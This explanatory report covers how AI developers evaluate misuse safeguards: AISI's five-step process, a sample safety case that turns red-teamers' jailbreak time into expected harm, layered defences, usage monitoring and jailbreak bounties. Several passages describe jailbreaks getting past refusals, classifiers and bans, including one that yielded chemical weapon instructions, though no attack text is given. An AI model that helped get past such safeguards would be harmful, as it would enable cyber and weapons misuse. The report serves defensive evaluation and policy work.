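Safeguards on closed models can do little to restrict access to an ability once an unprotected model has it. In cybersecurity, they can therefore give defenders roughly seven months at most, counting from the closed model's release, although defenders who see the ability coming can start earlier. That may be long enough to fix many known flaws in well-run systems, but many organisations update their software slowly. The open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

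The gap could widen again because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026. AISI's estimate does not show how soon open-weight models will match them. It is based on only a few simulated networks without active defenders, and AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance. The estimate also does not cover biology, where the delay could be longer or shorter.

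Defenders need access to the best models to make use of the delay, but safeguards can block security professionals along with criminals. The delay also depends on the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can try Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI's results suggest that getting past their safeguards would take few resources. Strong safeguards at two companies therefore delay attackers much less than they would if every leading company had them.

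## What does AISI advise developers to do?

AISI's advice is meant for all developers of advanced models, including those whose safeguards it has never tested. It starts with a five-step process that AISI published in February 2025 and summarised in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. AISI consulted developers while writing the process and added a template of questions for companies to answer as they work through the steps. It hoped companies would then test their safeguards in similar ways and describe the results in similar terms.

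### Five steps for one requirement

AISI advises companies to begin by stating what their safeguards must do, and suggests rewriting existing rules as requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The company should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. It might choose a criminal who works alone, has little hacking experience and has no inside help. It could then test its safeguards against that kind of attacker, whereas a promise to stop every attacker, including foreign intelligence agencies, would probably fail at once.

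Next, the company lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI divides them into three groups:

- **System safeguards** stop people who can already use the system from getting harmful help. The company in the example might use refusal training and classifiers.
- **Access safeguards** keep attackers out of the system altogether. The company might check customers' identities and ban suspicious accounts.
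- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the other two groups working over time. The company might pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks and retrain its classifiers on them.

The plan leaves out protection against theft of the model, which AISI treats as a separate subject.

In the third step, the company gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It might hire red-teamers to try to get the model's help with malware, testing each safeguard separately and then all of them together. It could also run a fixed set of harmful requests, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess the company's evidence, because a company that wants to release a product has a reason to interpret its own results generously.

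The fourth step is to plan further tests, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that worked at release. The example company might repeat its tests every three months and whenever a serious jailbreak becomes public.

Finally, the company decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. It writes down its reasons, shows them to outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version without the sensitive details. This step is the hardest because the five steps include no pass mark. If the red-teamers needed 40 hours to get working malware, for example, the company still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough.

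### From attacker effort to expected harm

Three months later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposed a way to make that decision. AISI wrote it with researchers from MIT, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The paper presents a sample safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a given use. In the example, an imaginary company must show that its AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

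The company first asks experts to list the harmful requests that an attacker would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. The company plots a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. The curve is more informative than AISI's usual measure, which is only the time an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

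Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks to work out how long the penalty should be. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods the testers cannot use.

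The next step is an "uplift model", which turns the delay into an estimate of harm. It calculates risk by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps working. Time spent getting past safeguards does not advance the project, so:

chance of success with safeguards after (work time + evasion time) = chance of success without safeguards after (work time)

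In an example with hypothetical numbers, 20 people a year attempt an attack, each gives up after 30 weeks, and each success causes £1 billion of damage. An attacker who uses the assistant makes ten requests per week of project work. The red-teamers needed 12 weeks to get 150 requests, enough for 15 weeks of work, past the refusals and classifiers. They would also have been banned six times, and each ban would have added half a week, so the total delay is 15 weeks. An attacker therefore needs 30 weeks to do what would take 15 weeks without safeguards.

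| Hypothetical situation | Chance of success in 30 weeks | Expected damage per year | Uplift over no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | £200 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | £2 billion | £1.8 billion |
| Assistant with safeguards | 3% | £600 million | £400 million |

If the company had set its limit at £500 million of added damage per year, it could release the assistant. The full model works the same way, except that some attackers persist longer than others.

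Many of the inputs have to come from expert judgement, since large attacks by people with little training are rare. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and try to compensate with cautious assumptions. For instance, their red-teamers are more skilled than the attackers they stand in for, and can start with whichever requests are easiest. But a company that is cautious at every stage may greatly overestimate the danger and hold back a useful product.

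### When risk rises after release

A safety case can go out of date quickly, because far more people attack a system once it is public. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company keep red-teaming after release. Its testers search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would, and the company feeds the results into the uplift model. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the limit, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

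The choice of one month is arbitrary, but the paper shows how a company could check whether it is short enough. In a simulation, many attacks began at random times, and a universal jailbreak became available on a chosen day. Attackers still had months of work to do, so risk did not jump at once. With the example's settings, risk took three months to pass the limit, which left the company time to act.

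In the hypothetical example above, a universal jailbreak that removed the whole delay would eventually raise the uplift from £400 million to £1.8 billion. The company would have to act even if it had no fix ready, which could be a difficult decision if millions of customers used the product for harmless work.

A month would be too long for an attack that takes only a few days, and their paper leaves such attacks as an open problem. This limitation has probably become more serious since 2025, at least for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues model an assistant that answers questions while a person does the work. By 2026, some jailbreaks AISI found in OpenAI's models let the AI itself carry out long cyber tasks, which could leave a company much less time to respond.

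### How would real attackers respond?

The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that safeguards use up attackers' time but do not change how many people try or how long they persist. In the hypothetical example, if half the attackers gave up as soon as they met the safeguards, the uplift would fall to £100 million. But attackers who were making progress might keep going. If they worked for 45 weeks instead of 30, and this raised their chance of success to 6 per cent, the uplift would be £1 billion, twice the company's limit. Red-teaming cannot show which response is more likely, because red-teamers are doing a job rather than deciding whether to continue a real attack.

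Bans raise a similar problem, because their effect depends on the attacker. A ban might frighten a beginner into stopping, especially if the company also reports serious cases to the police, as the imaginary company does. In that case, counting a ban as half a week of delay understates its value. An experienced criminal might buy many accounts in advance and lose almost no time. If bans caused no delay in the hypothetical example, attackers would get nearly 17 weeks of useful work out of their 30. If that raised their chance of success to 3.6 per cent, the uplift would be £520 million, and the company could no longer justify release.

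The sample safety case covers only individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Some real attackers are better organised. The terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans, according to AI Frontiers, and Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. In a group, one person can work on jailbreaks while others work on the rest of the attack, so safeguards may delay the attack much less than the safety case predicts.

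Attackers can also switch to another company's model. The uplift model assumes that they keep making the same requests to the same assistant, and it compares the result with what would happen if that assistant did not exist. If a poorly protected rival is already available, a new assistant may add little risk even when its own safeguards are weak. A company could then pass its own test while the total risk stayed high.

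The exercise is still useful because a company that writes down its assumptions about attackers lets other people challenge them, which is harder when it says only that its safeguards are strong. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible approach for companies to adapt. Companies might also reduce risk outside the AI system. For example, if better-defended infrastructure halved the damage from each successful attack, every damage figure in the table would halve too.

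### Layers and monitoring

The imaginary company uses refusal training, identity checks, classifiers, bans, a bounty for jailbreaks and daily updates to fix new weaknesses. AISI favours layers like these because an attacker has to get past all of them. If two layers each miss a tenth of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only about one attack in a hundred gets past both. Real layers often do worse because they share weaknesses. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same disguised requests, so a new layer helps most when it detects a different sign of misuse.

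The AI Security Institute, whose automated attack defeated leading classifiers in February 2026, recommends that developers monitor patterns of use as well as check each exchange. By looking at a whole account, or at several related ones, developers can spot the run of failed attempts that usually comes before a working jailbreak, or a series of harmless-looking questions that together could help someone build a weapon.

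Such monitoring requires the company to keep some record of what users do, but some business customers pay for a service that stores none of their data. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public trial of a system intended to detect misuse without keeping these customers' data. Even good monitoring at one company will miss an attacker who spreads the work across several companies.

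Leading developers already combine blocking with monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, describes both as parts of OpenAI's "defense in depth". GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists monitoring and access control among the main current practices, along with filtering dangerous training data, further training and tests before release.

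### Paying for jailbreaks

Companies need to hear about the jailbreaks that outsiders find. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which considers how far the software industry's methods can help. The agencies suggested good practice for bounties and for disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report jailbreaks. According to Professional Security, the advice drew on AISI's safeguard tests and its experience judging Gray Swan's competition. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the agencies thought the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could help keep safeguards effective after release.

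AI safeguards are similar to software in that outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff miss, and they are more likely to report them if the company replies, fixes the problem and gives them credit.

The comparison with software security works less well when a company tries to fix a flaw. An engineer can often trace a software bug to particular lines of code and correct them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shapes a machine-learning model, so its weaknesses are harder to locate precisely, even when they are easy to exploit. Security researchers often publish the details of a software bug after it is fixed, but doing this with a jailbreak is risky because close variations of it may still work.

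One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Existing bounties make coordination difficult. Rich Barton-Cooper, of MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A participant who finds that the same attack works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company.

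Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several fields and asks users to report bad answers within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent Grok's maker a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

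Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that is much closer to normal practice in software. It does not pay, but anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish their findings at a time agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to handle reports for every company. It would grade the reports, alert everyone affected and give companies a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish. A centre called CERT/CC has coordinated software disclosures in a similar way since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws.

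### Shared standards

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) mainly covers risks that now appear while companies are still developing a model. In it, AISI says it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, not impose requirements. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the post as guidance on training and evaluation. The 2025 publications therefore seem to remain AISI's main advice on misuse safeguards.

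Two other organisations have proposed standards that would make companies easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, asks companies to report results on shared tests, including how often their safeguards block harmless questions. It also asks for separate results for each major version of a service, because a company may sell the same model with different protections. AISI's work with OpenAI supports this request, since some of the weaknesses it found came from product settings. GovAI would require stronger safeguards as models provide more uplift, and would give approved scientists access to abilities that are blocked for other users. It also outlines "safeguard levels", which would use evidence about the model, access controls and monitoring to judge which attackers a system can withstand.

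FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is narrower but easier to apply. It defines a set of known attacks that every leading model should resist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the standard requires only defences that other developers already use, so a company that fails cannot easily argue that it is unrealistic. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

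A low standard that every company meets might delay attackers more than another improvement at the best-defended companies, though passing it would not show that a model can resist a skilled attacker. GovAI's proposal would describe a company's defences more fully, but so far it covers only biology and its levels are preliminary.

### Are developers following the advice?

Some companies do what AISI recommends, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to AISI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025. But its first edition dates from August 2024, before AISI published its five steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also launched their bounties before the September 2025 advice.

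Developers' interest in safety cases is clearer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims to justify releases with misuse safety cases, including cases that rely on safeguards. It cites work by Irving, AISI's chief scientist, when defining the term. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring similar documents and ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", although its guidelines cover how models are trained, not misuse by customers. None of these documents is a finished safety case for a company's misuse safeguards.

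Companies' use of outside testers also seems to fall short of AISI's advice. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. AI Frontiers says a C+ indicates uneven testing and "little external input".
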